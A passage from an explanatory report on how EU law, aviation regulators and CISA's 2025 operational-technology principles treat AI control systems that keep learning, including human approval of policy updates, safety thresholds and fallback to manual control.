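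High-risk systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after them. The recital that explains this grace period does not mention systems that learn, so it is unclear how much nightly updates could change a policy before the system's design counted as significantly changed.

The amendment moves industrial machines, including many robots, out of the main part of the Act and directs the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment's list of provisions that the new rules must reflect covers Article 15 but not Article 43(4), so robot makers can't assume that the exemption for planned learning will carry over.

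### Aviation and critical infrastructure

Aviation has taken a stricter approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, not models that learn in operation. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but does not itself approve or forbid controllers that learn in flight.

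The main international advice for critical infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published in December 2025. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, including building management systems. The guidance is voluntary.

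CISA and its partners advise operators to consider established technology before AI, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems with a system in direct control can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other triggers that give a person the chance to intervene. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, keep a record of a known good state to restore, and make sure staff can still run the equipment by hand.

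No one could approve every action of a fast or large system. The 104 hotel units would make about 30,000 valve decisions a day, and Google's operators found even manual review of cooling recommendations too laborious. But an operator could approve one new policy each morning, after automatic tests, while a safety filter checked individual actions.

The guidance from CISA and its partners lists drift as a risk and tells operators to keep refining their models with new data, but to validate them in simulation before deployment. It disagrees with Behdin and colleagues mainly about who should decide when the policy changes. Behdin and colleagues think human control over the timing limits what the system can learn, while CISA and its partners want people to be able to step in before a bad update causes harm.
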